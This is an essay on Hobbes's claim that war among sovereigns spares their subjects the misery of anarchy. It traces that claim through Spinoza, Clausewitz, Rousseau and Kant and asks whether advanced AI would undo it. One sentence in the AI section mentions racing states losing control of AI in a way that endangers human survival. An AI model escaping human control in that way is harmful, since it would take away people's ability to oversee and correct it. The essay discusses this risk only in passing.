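# Hobbes's claim that anarchy among sovereigns is milder than among individuals, and whether advanced AI undoes it

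## Hobbes's claim and the question AI raises

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher best known for arguing that people should submit to a government of undivided and unlimited power, because life with no government would be far worse. His most famous statement of the case is *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 13, he describes how individuals would live if nobody ruled them, then turns briefly to kings, who have no ruler. He writes that kings stay armed against one another at all times, yet their subjects escape the misery that individuals without government would suffer. Hobbes makes this point in a single sentence, but it still matters because states still have no government above them. The question now is whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would make it false.

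Hobbes was thinking mostly of civil war. His work as tutor to the Cavendishes, a noble family, brought him close to the quarrel between King Charles I and Parliament. He left for France in 1640, fearing for his safety, and stayed until 1651. England's civil wars, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* dates to 1642–46 and 1648–51, fell almost entirely within those years, and the victors executed the king and declared a republic. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that the "disorders of the present time" prompted the book, and that his only aim was to show how protection and obedience depend on each other. Relations between states were a side matter, which Hedley Bull, in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), compares to a small cupboard in the vast mansion of Hobbes's philosophy.

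### Life without a common power

Chapter 13, in Part I of the book ("Of Man"), starts from equality. Hobbes grants that people differ in strength and wit, but argues that the differences are never large enough to make anyone safe from the rest. The weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot both enjoy, they become enemies.

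Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in human nature: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (seventeenth-century English for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, over things as slight as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Of these, diffidence does the most to turn occasional quarrels into a general condition. Two farmers might each be content to be left alone, but neither knows the other's intentions, and whoever strikes first has the advantage of surprise. If one considers attacking as a precaution, the other can foresee this and so has a reason to attack sooner. Hobbes calls this anticipation, by which he means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a danger. He adds that a few people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and that because of them even peaceable people must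 expand, since those who only defend themselves will not last long.

So the argument does not require most people to be wicked. The historian Richard Tuck, whom Grewal quotes in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), describes Hobbes's people as fearful rather than aggressive, and as fighting because they disagree about what will keep them safe. Scholars still disagree about exactly what causes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* lists several possible causes, including short-sightedness, the pride of a minority, and a situation in which the sensible choice for each person is bad for everybody.

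Hobbes calls the result war, but he uses the word for any period in which people are known to be ready to fight and there is no assurance that they won't. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Later writers call the condition of people with no government over them the state of nature. For Hobbes, this condition is a state of war even on days when nobody fights.

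In such a condition, Hobbes writes, there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain". By industry he means productive work of any kind. Nobody sows a field that a stranger will probably reap months later. Most of what he lists next disappears for the same reason: shipping, imported goods, large buildings, heavy machinery, geography, the reckoning of time, arts and letters. Worst of all, he says, is the constant fear of violent death, and the life of man is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". This takes very little actual fighting, because the constant threat of robbery discourages a farmer almost as much as violence does.

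People in this condition can see that peace would be better. Hobbes thinks reason leads them to seek it, and to give up their right to take whatever they judge they need, so long as others do the same. But anyone who gives up that right alone makes himself prey. As Hobbes writes in chapter 17, in *Part II*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also argues that joining a small band doesn't make people secure, because a few extra men on the other side will decide the fight. A large crowd without a leader will quarrel over how to use its strength, and an alliance formed for one war will fall apart once the enemy has gone.

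The remaining option is a common power, an authority strong enough to make everyone keep the peace. Each person agrees with every other to hand the right of governing himself to one man or assembly. Hobbes calls the holder of this power the sovereign, and everybody else a subject. A conqueror who spares the defeated in return for their obedience also becomes their sovereign. Either way, the purpose is to make people secure enough, against foreigners and each other, to feed themselves by their own work and live contentedly. Subjects no longer owe obedience to a sovereign who cannot provide that security.

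### Sovereigns as gladiators

Hobbes expected readers to doubt that anyone had ever lived like this. He concedes that the whole world never did, but offers three examples of the condition. Many peoples in America, he believed, had no government beyond the family. In a civil war, people who used to live peacefully fall into a similar condition. And in all ages, he writes, sovereigns have lived "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts, garrisons and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. No common power stands over them, so by his definition they are at war even when they are not fighting.

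Grewal considers this the only sure example Hobbes had. He also reports Tuck's suggestion that philosophers of the period may have first observed princes living without a ruler over them, and then imagined lone individuals in the same position.

But the example is awkward for Hobbes. The kings of Europe had stood in the posture of gladiators for centuries, and their people still ploughed, traded and wrote books, so a reader could fairly conclude that a state of nature is nothing much to fear. Hobbes replies in the next sentence that because sovereigns "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", their condition does not lead to the misery that goes with "the liberty of particular men", meaning the liberty of private individuals who have no ruler.

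The word "thereby" is important here, and on the most natural reading it refers to the armed posture itself. The same forts and garrisons that threaten the neighbours shelter the people behind them. A man alone in the state of nature has to both guard and plough his field, but a kingdom can divide the labour, so that soldiers hold the frontier and judges punish thieves while everyone else ploughs.

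Bull reads the passage in much this way. The same powers that confront each other as armed rivals also make social life possible within their borders, and Hobbes may have thought this worth the danger. Bull tests the idea by considering total disarmament. If by some miracle all states agreed to scrap their armies, they would still keep forces for order at home. Those forces would start to matter in their dealings with one another, and the old dangers would return. He thinks few people would choose to live without any such forces in order to be rid of the dangers.

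### What Hobbes claims, and for whom

Hobbes asserts here that the state of war between sovereigns does not bring their subjects the misery of individuals living without government. We can call this the "mildness claim". It concerns only subjects, since Hobbes says the sovereigns themselves live in "continual jealousies".

Hobbes's claim is also only a comparison, that life under a king with armed enemies is better than life with no government at all. It is consistent with a family losing everything when an invading army burns their town. Bull is careful on this point when he paraphrases Hobbes. He writes that the lives of people inside such states are not solitary, and not *necessarily* poor, nasty, brutish or short. Hobbes does not call war between sovereigns harmless or rare, and by his definition of war they are never at peace.

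Hobbes's claim depends partly on how bad anarchy among individuals is. John Locke, writing a few decades after Hobbes, thought people would be better off in a state of nature than under the arbitrary power of an absolute ruler, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Anyone who agrees with Locke will accept Hobbes's claim only if war between states is much less severe than Hobbes needed it to be.

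The word "because" also makes Hobbes's claim conditional. Subjects escape the misery because their sovereigns protect their work, so he gives no reason to expect that they will be spared where a sovereign cannot protect it or no longer cares to. His reason also covers only part of the misery. By his own account, the worst thing about life without government is the fear of violent death, yet the sentence about sovereigns mentions only industry. Courts and constables can relieve people's fear of their neighbours, but not their fear of a foreign army. Hobbes seems to assume that the foreign army is the smaller worry for most subjects, most of the time. Whether he had good grounds for that depends on what he wrote elsewhere about war and conquest.

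### The domestic analogy

Many readers have concluded from the gladiator passage that states, like individuals, need a common power to live in peace, and that the world therefore needs a single government. Hobbes did not draw this conclusion. Bull made the name "domestic analogy" familiar for this reasoning. By his definition, which Suganami quotes in *Reflections on the Domestic Analogy* (1986), someone using the analogy reasons from the experience of individuals within a society to that of states, and concludes that order among states requires the institutions of domestic society to be repeated "on a universal scale".

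States live in anarchy, which in this debate means only that there is no common power above them. They can still trade with one another, send ambassadors and sign treaties. Hobbes considers this anarchy a state of nature and therefore a state of war, but he never proposes a sovereign over the sovereigns. He can hardly have overlooked the idea, since, as Grewal points out, he knew that Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole earth.

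Scholars disagree about why Hobbes did not propose a common power over states. His own claim that anarchy among states is milder supplies at least one reason: individuals submit to a sovereign to escape a misery that the subjects of rival kings have already escaped. Bull suggests another, which is that people also join together to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy. This reason seems weaker, since fear of one another is enough to make Hobbes's individuals covenant. If war between states did reduce subjects to the misery of the state of nature, Hobbes's reasoning would give them grounds to set up a common power over states, and he would need a further argument to resist that conclusion.

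### Advanced AI

In late 2026, advanced AI means general-purpose systems that carry out long pieces of skilled work, such as writing and testing software, with little help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that tests such systems, reports that publicly available systems are rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, does not yet exist and is further off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum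 and Dung, 2026) describes several ways it, or the race to build it, might change relations between states. The first state to build it might become powerful enough to overpower all the others. Automated warfare might leave rulers too little time to think in a crisis. Fear of falling behind might start a war, and the racing states might lose control of the AI itself, which could endanger human survival. Other possibilities bear directly on industry in Hobbes's sense. Cyberattacks might damage subjects' livelihoods without an army crossing the frontier. And if automated labour becomes the source of a state's economic strength, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests it could, rulers may stop needing their subjects' work.

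## Why Hobbes thought subjects could bear war between states, 1640 to 1668

Hobbes gives his reason for the mildness claim in only one clause of *Leviathan*. But he wrote about armies, spies, conquest and the duties of rulers for almost thirty years, and those remarks show fairly well what he was relying on. He seldom connects them, so readers have to infer part of the argument.

Armitage (2006), in *Hobbes and the Foundations of Modern International Thought*, goes through the remarks in chronological order. In *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes offers little beyond practical advice that a ruler should be able to raise soldiers, keep money, ships and fortified places ready, and avoid unnecessary wars. He seems to have noticed only later that states are themselves an example of the state of nature. He makes this point in his Latin treatise *De Cive* ("On the Citizen", 1642), where he calls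 countries so many camps fortified against each other and compares kingdoms watching one another across their borders to gladiators. He repeats the gladiator comparison in *Leviathan* (1651) and adds the sentence about industry after it.

### What upholds industry

On the strict reading of "thereby", the forts, garrisons and guns protect people's work. On a looser reading, sovereigns protect work by governing through laws and judges, and are also armed against each other. In that case the weapons don't protect anyone's work, and subjects would be better off if every king disarmed.

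Hobbes comes close to stating the stricter version in *De Cive*. In a chapter on the duties of rulers, he lists four benefits they can give their subjects in this life: defence against foreign enemies, peace at home, as much wealth as public security allows, and a harmless liberty. He says a ruler can do no more for people's happiness than keep them out of foreign and civil wars so that they may "quietly enjoy that wealth which they have purchased by their own industry". He then explains that defending them requires spies, soldiers, forts and money. Rulers who neglect these break the law of nature, and he considers the taxes that pay for them the price of peace. So arms make defence possible and defence makes work possible, which also seems to be the reasoning behind the sentence in *Leviathan* nine years later.

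Arms on the frontier can't be the whole explanation, because a garrison fifty miles away won't stop a farmer's neighbours from taking his crop. In *International Anarchy Reconsidered*, Balatsos (2024) thinks relations between states are less brutish than life in the state of nature mainly because people already live under sovereigns, which allows them to have industry and trade. These then draw the states closer together.

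A kingdom with guns but no judges would soon lose its industry to robbers and feuding lords, while one with judges but no guns might do well until a neighbour attacked. In chapter 17 Hobbes makes the common power responsible for both defence and peace at home. So "thereby" probably does refer to the weapons, but they uphold industry only if their owner also keeps the peace at home and if they can keep an enemy away from the fields. Hobbes mentions neither condition in the sentence. He could take the second for granted, since an army in his day usually had to get past the frontier before it could do much harm to the people behind it.

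### Five conditions

War between sovereigns spares their subjects in the way Hobbes describes only if five conditions hold: subjects' work is protected, subjects can survive a defeat, rulers have time to respond to a threat, rival states are roughly equal in power, and rulers depend on their subjects. Hobbes includes only the first in the sentence about industry. He supplies the material for the other four elsewhere, usually while discussing other topics, and never lists them as conditions.

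Hobbes sets a standard of protection well above mere survival but far from perfect. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he writes that the safety a sovereign owes his people is more than "a bare preservation" and includes the comforts they earn by lawful work. In *De Cive*, he says that a ruler provides for safety by general laws and need not look after particular individuals. The ruler has done his duty if he secures the welfare of most people and makes it last as long as he can. The mildness claim would therefore be refuted if most people in a country had stopped expecting to keep what they made, but not by the burning of a frontier town.

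Some sovereigns lose their wars, so it also matters that their subjects can survive defeat. A man who loses a fight in the state of nature may well die, whereas the subject of a defeated king can submit to the victor. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, discusses the two main passages. In chapter 21 Hobbes calls sovereignty mortal, "subject to violent death by foreign war". In chapter 29 he says that when the enemy has won a final victory and the sovereign can no longer protect anyone, the commonwealth dissolves and every man is "at liberty to protect himself" as he thinks best, including by submitting to the victor. Jaede concludes that a state can die without its members dying. A conqueror can take it apart and rebuild it under his own rule.

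Hobbes had some reason to think conquerors would be content with this. In *De Cive* he says they all want subjects who are strong in body and mind, because such people serve them better. He also thought that an enemy usually aims at the sovereign, whom he compares in *The Elements of Law* to the head of a body. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan* he claims that when people lived in small families, even robbers left their victims their lives and farm tools as a matter of honour.

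But a liberty to submit is useful only if the victor accepts the submission, and nothing in these passages shows that he always will. Subjects do not escape the fighting either, since Hobbes says at the end of *Leviathan* that each of them ought "to protect in war the authority" that protects him in peace. Jaede finds no reflection anywhere in Hobbes's works on the damage that pillaging armies do, which is strange given that he lived through the Thirty Years' War.

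*De Cive*'s advice on defence implies that a ruler needs time to respond. Hobbes compares a ruler's spies to the threads of a web, without which a spider in its hole couldn't know when to come out. But warning is useless without preparation. Raising soldiers after the first blow is "too late at least, if not impossible". Hobbes likens a ruler who builds no forts until the enemy has invaded to the Athenian orator Demosthenes's clumsy country fighters, who kept moving their shields to wherever the last blow had landed. Money takes longest to raise because people hate parting with it, so a ruler has to save it in peacetime.

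A man alone in the state of nature can do little to discover his neighbours' plans or protect himself, and anyone can attack him while he sleeps. Grewal argues that states have less reason to strike first because they can learn more about their neighbours' plans and defend themselves better. If so, diffidence, the motive that did most to set individuals against each other, is weaker among sovereigns. Hobbes doesn't draw this conclusion himself, but his advice to rulers assumes that a watchful one will usually see an attack coming and that a prepared one will survive the first assault.

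The idea of rough parity comes from chapter 17, where Hobbes asks how many people must join together to be safe. He answers that it depends on the enemy. They are enough when the enemy's advantage is not "of so visible and conspicuous moment" as to settle the war and tempt him to begin it. Jaede shows that Hobbes had said almost the same in *The Elements of Law*. The reason is partly arithmetical. Three extra men will decide a fight between bands of five but hardly matter between armies of twenty thousand, so large groups can differ a little in size without either being sure of winning. Hobbes thought unity and money mattered too. A large but divided people could fall to a few who agreed with each other, and an empty treasury invited neighbouring kings to encroach.

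Hobbes is discussing how large a commonwealth has to be, so applying his remark to parity among several commonwealths extends it. The extension is small, because the enemies he has in mind include foreign states.

Subjects can't punish a sovereign who fails to protect them, because by Hobbes's account they have authorised everything he does, and no court can enforce his duty to keep them safe. But Hobbes thought self-interest gave the sovereign a motive to protect them. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he writes that a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects", and that no king can be rich or secure if his people are too poor or too weak to fight a war. He had already written in *De Cive* that the power of the citizens is the power of whoever rules them. Evrigenis, in *Early Modern Political Economy of Security*, describes the proper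 relationship between sovereign and subjects as symbiotic, because the benefits of each depend on those of the other.

In chapter 19 of Leviathan, where he defends monarchy against rule by assemblies, Hobbes concedes that a ruler usually prefers his private interest when it conflicts with the public interest. He trusts monarchs because he thinks the two interests coincide in a monarchy. By the same reasoning, nobody should trust a monarch who no longer got his wealth and soldiers from his subjects. Defeat would also become more dangerous if victors had no use for the defeated, since conquerors spare people for much the same reason that kings protect them.

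### Wolves, rebels and Ireland

Some of Hobbes's other remarks make war between states sound much worse. Armitage uses the best known, from the dedication of *De Cive*, as the epigraph to his essay. Hobbes says there that two old maxims are both true. "Man is a god to man" describes fellow citizens, and "man is a wolf to man" describes commonwealths. These lines conflict with the mildness claim less than they seem to, because that claim is roughly that a subject can live peacefully with his fellow citizens while his king deals with hostile states.

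Other passages are harder to reconcile with Hobbes's claim that anarchy is milder among sovereigns. In *De Cive*, after recommending forts and spies, he adds that rulers should do whatever will weaken the foreigners they suspect, "whether by sleight, or force". In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he describes cities and kingdoms enlarging their territory on any pretext of danger, and says that they do this justly if they have no other way to be secure. This is the same anticipation that drives individuals to attack one another. Forts and spies may make it less urgent among kings, but Hobbes didn't think they ended it.

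Hobbes also remarks, in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, that foreign states "let slip few occasions" to weaken their neighbours by supporting rebels. The Pope backed Thomas Becket, the Archbishop of Canterbury, against Henry II, and the French backed the barons against King John. This may be the most awkward passage for the mildness claim. Hobbes feared civil war above all, and he thought it brought people close to the state of nature. If rival sovereigns encourage civil wars in each other's kingdoms, their rivalry can bring subjects the misery that the claim says they escape.

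In *Behemoth*, a history of the English civil wars that he wrote late in life, Hobbes complained that neighbouring princes too often favour one another's rebels. The historian Noel Malcolm quotes this complaint in his National Interest essay *What Hobbes Really Said*. Hobbes thought princes should form a league against rebellion instead. He probably put more faith in good government, since few subjects would take foreign money if they understood why they obeyed.

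In *A Dialogue Between a Philosopher and a Student of the Common Laws of England*, which Armitage dates to 1666, a lawyer says that nobody should expect lasting peace between two nations. Mutual fear may keep them quiet for a while, but "upon every visible advantage they will invade one another". Armitage takes this as Hobbes's own opinion, which Grewal thinks is rash. Hobbes disdained the lawyer's profession and wrote the book to undermine his views. He also left it unfinished and withheld it from publication. The lawyer goes on to say that clergymen should teach people obedience from Scripture, which Grewal considers very un-Hobbesian.

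The point about clergymen is weak. In *De Cive*, Hobbes complains that false doctrines came partly from the pulpit, but his remedy is for universities to teach true ones to young men, who will then instruct the common people. He objected to what preachers taught more than to the practice of teaching obedience. Grewal's other doubts are reasonable but matter little, because the lawyer's remark closely resembles what Hobbes says in his own voice in chapter 17 about odds that tempt an enemy to attack. The lawyer adds that the most visible advantage arises when one nation obeys its king and the other doesn't. This supports the parity condition more than it undermines the mildness claim, though it does mean that a kingdom which falls into disorder should expect its neighbours to take advantage.

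Ireland is a harder case. In *Behemoth*, as Jaede reports, Hobbes writes that Oliver Cromwell, the general who later ruled England, subdued the Irish with "horrid executions", "having killed or exterminated a great part of them". The Irish had been subjects of the English king, so this was not strictly a war between sovereigns, and one of the book's speakers blames the misery on religious doctrines. Still, Hobbes plainly knew that a victor might destroy a population instead of governing it. In *Leviathan*, he counts settlements on land "made void then by war" as colonies. He tells settlers not to exterminate the people they find, but to make them live closer together and farm more intensively. Such settlers want the land more than they want the people on it, so Hobbes's reasons for expecting mercy from a conqueror don't cover them.

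### The realist reading and its critics

Many twentieth-century writers on international relations treated Hobbes as a founder of realism, which holds that states with no government above them must rely on their own power and can't trust each other much. Malcolm collects examples in his National Interest essay. E. H. Carr ranked Hobbes as the second great realist, after Machiavelli. Martin Wight thought Hobbes saw politics as only the art of getting and keeping power, and Hans Morgenthau attributed to him the view that there is no morality outside the state.

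Hobbes's reputation as a theorist of international relations is fairly recent. Armitage finds that neither the first textbooks on the subject nor the first studies of Hobbes's thought treated him as one. Scholars gave him that role only after they had come to agree, in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, that relations between states were anarchic. His reputation also depends on selective quotation. The passage that realists often cite as evidence, reproduced in Monthathip's *International anarchy?* (2025), stops at the words "posture of war", one sentence before the remark about industry.

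Malcolm replies to the realists that Hobbes never meant the parallel between individuals and states to be strict. It is exact in one respect. As Grewal quotes Malcolm, commonwealths, like individuals in the state of nature, have no legal duties to outsiders. But the danger they face is different. Hobbes's proof that each individual lives under a constant threat to his existence depends on individuals being equal. Once people have formed a state, Malcolm argues in the National Interest essay, that threat drops away, and they have much less motive to threaten people in other states. A sovereign can also look beyond survival. His office is to promote his subjects' benefit, and Hobbes expected him to do so through trade, treaties and defensive leagues.

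This fits the text better than the realist reading, because it explains why Hobbes describes the gladiators and then immediately reassures his readers. Balatsos goes further and treats trade as a force for peace. He relies on *The Elements of Law*, in which Hobbes makes it a law of nature that people should allow commerce to everyone equally. But Armitage points out that Hobbes left this law out of both *De Cive* and *Leviathan*, and thinks Hobbes came to believe that nobody could enforce it in the state of nature. Hobbes still regarded trade as useful, but there is less evidence that he expected it to prevent wars.

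Grewal, who offers the most hopeful reading, thinks Hobbes expected a well-ordered state to be peaceful abroad as well as at home, much as Kant later expected of republics. He starts from *The Elements of Law*, where Hobbes counts as a person's power only the amount by which it exceeds someone else's, and traces the passions to this comparison. Glory, for instance, is what people feel when they imagine themselves stronger than a rival. A sovereign makes his subjects equal to one another, so Grewal infers that glory and fear would fade among them, and that a state made up of such people would be little inclined to wage aggressive war.

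Hobbes did think war was a poor way to get rich. In *De Cive* he compares it to dice, with which "many lose their estates, but few improve them". In the dedication, as Grewal notes, he says that if people understood human action as exactly as they understand geometry, they would enjoy a peace so secure that they would probably never have to fight again, except over space as the population grew.

But the sovereign decides on war, and nobody makes the sovereign equal to anyone. Grewal concedes in a note that the change in people's passions is easiest to understand in a democracy, and that it is unclear whether a monarch would undergo it. Hobbes himself adds, in a line Grewal quotes, that for now people keep fighting endlessly, with pens as well as swords. In *Leviathan* he says that sovereigns live in jealousy of one another "in all times", and makes no exception for well-ordered states. Grewal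 calls his picture of a world of such states speculative, and it is probably best read as an account of what Hobbes hoped for. The mildness claim doesn't depend on it, because Hobbes thought subjects were already escaping the misery under the quarrelsome kings of his own day.

Monthathip also rejects the realist reading, but on historical grounds. Hobbes was responding to religious civil war and to English colonies in America, and he built his theory on the individual's right of self-preservation. Monthathip argues that this right does not pass from individuals to states, which can cease to exist while their citizens live on. A ruler is therefore not justified in accumulating power just to preserve the state, and doing so would be a mistake anyway because it tends to endanger citizens' lives. Monthathip also adopts Murray Forsyth's earlier distinction between a bare state of nature, in which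 each person considers only his own right, and a milder one, in which people have already learned through reason to form groups and recognise each other's rights. States belong to the milder kind because their existence shows that people have begun to follow reason.

Monthathip is right that Hobbes values the state for the sake of the people in it, and this supports the idea that subjects can survive their state's defeat. But the limit on seeking power seems too strict. Armitage quotes Hobbes's statement in *Leviathan* that every sovereign has the same right to secure his people's safety as any man has to secure his own. A king who expands out of honest fear for his people is using that right, and in chapter 17 Hobbes is willing to call him just.

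Jaede asks more narrowly why equality should make individuals dangerous to each other but make states safer. Among individuals, anyone can kill anyone, so nobody is safe and everybody has some hope of winning. States are equal in a different way. Each has a similar number of people who obey one sovereign, and none can expect an easy victory. Jaede calls this equality artificial, because people made it by building states, and argues that it discourages attack.

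Equality probably restrains states but not individuals because a state can withstand a sudden attack. A weak man can stab a strong one in his sleep, but nobody can destroy a kingdom with forts and a million subjects that quickly. If so, parity restrains states only as long as a surprise attack can't decide the war before they have time to respond.

Some political theorists have held nearly the opposite view. Grewal cites Glen Newey and Charles Beitz for the suggestion that states are so obviously unequal that fear does not lead them to attack each other. This is partly right, since a small state can't hope to make itself safer by attacking a large one. But inequality restrains only the weaker side, and Hobbes says more than once that the stronger side will be tempted. Jaede's explanation fits those passages better, even though Hobbes never says outright that equal states are peaceful. The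 kingdoms of Europe were also not very equal, so small states would have needed allies to make up the difference.

### Why Hobbes proposed no world sovereign

A world sovereign could in principle arise as any other does, by agreement or by conquest. Hobbes never discusses a world sovereign directly, but he had reasons to reject both routes.

If the mildness claim is true, sovereigns would have no motive to agree to a world state, and this is how Armitage and Malcolm both explain Hobbes's silence about one. Later writers who wanted a world state on Hobbes's principles have mostly argued that modern weapons give states the motive they lacked in his time.

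Hobbes can't rely on distrust among kings to explain why they wouldn't make such an agreement. Grewal quotes Michael Williams, a scholar of international relations, who objects that if distrust prevents states from making a contract, it should also have prevented individuals in the state of nature from making theirs. Grewal's own explanation is that Hobbes thought well-ordered states would make a world sovereign unnecessary. That explanation is only as strong as the case for thinking that such states would be peaceful.

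Malcolm's National Interest essay suggests a deeper reason in Hobbes's philosophy. For Hobbes, each person seeks peace for his own survival, and humanity as a whole has no purpose of its own that a world government might serve. Political authority comes from particular people who need protection, and he thought no larger body has the final authority of the state that protects them.

An agreement between sovereigns to set up a world power would also put their subjects at risk. In chapter 30 of Leviathan, Hobbes warns that if a sovereign loses the essential rights of sovereignty, the commonwealth dissolves and everyone returns to war with everyone else. One of these is the right to judge how to defend the people. A king who handed that right and his army to a world power would be asking his subjects to exchange a protector they already had for an untested one. This argument follows from Hobbes's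 view that people owe obedience in return for protection, though he doesn't make it himself.

Hobbes also doubted that conquest could unite the world, though Jaede notes he knew that great monarchies such as England and France had grown by it. In *Leviathan* he counts the "insatiable appetite" for enlarging dominion among the diseases of a commonwealth, and calls it bulimia. Conquests that never properly join the rest are often a burden, "with less danger lost than kept". The *Dialogue* compares kings who imitate Alexander the Great to people marching to and fro on a plank supported in the middle. When one end rises, the other falls. A ruler who set out to conquer the world would lose control of the first countries long before he reached the last.

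Hobbes's advice to sovereigns is much more modest. He tells them to keep their forts in repair and their treasuries full, avoid wars they don't need, and make alliances. He writes that leagues between commonwealths are lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

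## From Spinoza to total war, 1670 to 1945

Hobbes never plainly explains why a state should be harder to kill than a man, but the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza does in *Political Treatise*, unfinished at his death in 1677. He writes that two states relate to each other as two men do in the state of nature, except that a state can guard itself against conquest. A man can't, because he has to sleep every day, often falls ill or grieves, and eventually grows old. A garrison can overcome these limits because some soldiers keep watch while others sleep, and recruits replace the old.

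This explains why rulers have time to respond to a threat, which Hobbes assumed in his advice about spies and forts. Hobbes relied on a king's interest in having rich and strong subjects to argue that rulers depend on them. Spinoza adds that a government's power is the power of many people acting together, and that it shrinks when the government gives many of them a reason to combine against it.

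Spinoza still thinks states are enemies by nature, and that an alliance lasts only as long as the fear or hope behind it. In his view, a state that complains of betrayal can blame only its own foolishness. Some states also lack the advantage over individuals, because a state that fears a stronger neighbour, or can't survive without its help, is to that extent under the neighbour's control.

Spinoza was living in The Hague in 1672 when Louis XIV of France invaded the Dutch Republic and overran much of it within weeks. The Dutch flooded the land in front of Holland, which stopped the French army and gave allies time to join the war. These allies included the Habsburg Empire, Spain, Denmark and some German principalities, according to Rolf's *Order and Justice on an International Scale?* (2013), a thesis that tests Hobbes's picture of states against European history. The war lasted six years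 and killed 342,000 soldiers, and neither side gained much.

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, made a similar case from experience in *On War*. Bull later used Clausewitz and Spinoza to ask what nuclear weapons had changed, and he picks out two of Clausewitz's observations. The first is that war is always a series of blows, never a single instantaneous one, and rulers can think again after each. The second is that the results of war are never absolute, since even defeat may turn out to be "a passing evil that can be remedied".

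Clausewitz thought war could not consist of a single blow because no country can use all its strength at once. Its army may be ready, but its fortresses, rivers, population and allies contribute only as the war goes on. Prussia, his own country, was an example. Napoleon wrecked its army in 1806 and took about half its territory the next year, yet Prussian troops marched into Paris in 1814.

Hobbes expected subjects to outlive their state. Clausewitz adds that the state itself often recovers, which supports the idea that defeat is survivable, though he was generalising about armies that travelled on foot. Recovery is also better for sovereigns than for subjects, because a state that recovers can fight again.

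### Rousseau and Kant

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau reversed Hobbes's comparison in *A Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755). He imagines the first people as solitary and timid, with little to fight over until somebody fenced off land and called it his. Once some people had formed a society, everyone else had to form one too or submit to it. The new states had no common power over them, so the state of nature continued among them, with far larger forces than individuals had. Rousseau says that a single day's battle then killed more people than violence had killed over whole ages before states existed.

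Rousseau came back to the subject in some unfinished papers called *The State of War*. Part of them appears in *A Lasting Peace*, C. E. Vaughan's 1917 translation of his writings on war. In them he describes reading the jurists and admiring the peace that governments have established. Then he steps outside and sees hungry people crushed by a few rich ones, and burning fields and ten thousand dead on the horizon, and he calls all this "the fruit of your peaceful institutions."

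Rousseau thinks that people live under law as individuals while their nations are in the state of nature, so they suffer the evils of both conditions and are secure in neither. A ruler with no law above him uses force on his subjects in the name of law and on foreigners in the name of reason of state. Hobbes counted on the sovereign to protect people's work, but Rousseau replies that they also need protection from the sovereign.

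How much this damages the mildness claim depends partly on whether people without governments were ever as peaceful as Rousseau supposed. But Hobbes could answer that this hardly matters, because nobody in 1651 could choose to become a solitary forager. Rousseau himself didn't propose going back to the forest. The people who stood to lose their government were English farmers and shopkeepers with property, religious quarrels and muskets, and for them the likely alternative was civil war.

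His argument about size needs a different reply. A person's wants have limits, he says in the same papers, because a rich man's stomach is no bigger than a poor man's. A state is artificial and has no natural size, so it is large or small only by comparison with its neighbours. It becomes weaker whenever one of them grows, even if it hasn't changed itself. People are roughly equal by nature, but inequality among states can increase until one of them has swallowed the rest. If this is right, rough parity among states can't last, because each of them has a reason to upset it.

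Rousseau partly answers this himself. He writes that as a state expands, its citizens care less about it, and it eventually collapses under its own weight. Hobbes said much the same about conquests that are a greater burden to keep than to lose.

Rousseau also thinks a state loses so much of its force to friction among its citizens that the feeblest man is better equipped to preserve himself than the strongest state is. He and Spinoza disagree less than they seem to, because they have different dangers in mind. Spinoza is thinking of a surprise attack, which a guarded state withstands better than a sleeping man does, while Rousseau is thinking of citizens who stop acting together, a danger that a lone man doesn't face.

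Rousseau goes further than Hobbes on defeat. He argues that war takes place only between states, and that a state is nothing more than an agreement among people. Anyone who could dissolve the agreement at one stroke would therefore kill the state "without the loss of a single life". He also expects a conqueror to enslave people rather than kill them all, since otherwise nobody would be left to bring in the harvest or admire him.

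That is roughly why Hobbes expected mercy from victors, but Rousseau doesn't call the result peace. Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots, their serfs, and Rousseau considered the declaration superfluous because masters and slaves are already at war. He thought a harsh treaty likewise continues the war against an enemy who has lost the right of self-defence. So people may survive their state's defeat and still be miserable.

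Rousseau also did not trust rulers to look after the people they depended on. Discussing a plan for a European federation, he remarks that a king who goes to war seldom risks anything except his subjects' lives. The king may even find a defeat useful if it weakens restive subjects, and his ministers want wars because wars make them indispensable. The clever men at court, he says, would rather have a large territory with a few poor and submissive people than a happy and prosperous country.

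Rousseau is surely right that many kings did not share Hobbes's view that they needed prosperous subjects. But he also says that princes want money so they can command, and want to command so they can get money. A prince with those aims can't ruin everybody who pays him. His need for their money protects subjects as a group, though it does little for a village that the army marches through.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) questioned whether the weapons themselves benefit subjects. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argues that a standing army threatens neighbouring states by being ready to fight, so they enlarge their own armies in response, without limit. Eventually peace costs more than a short war would, and states attack one another to be rid of the expense. In an earlier essay, which Rolf quotes, Kant says that states feel the distress of "tense and unremitting preparations"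 even in peacetime.

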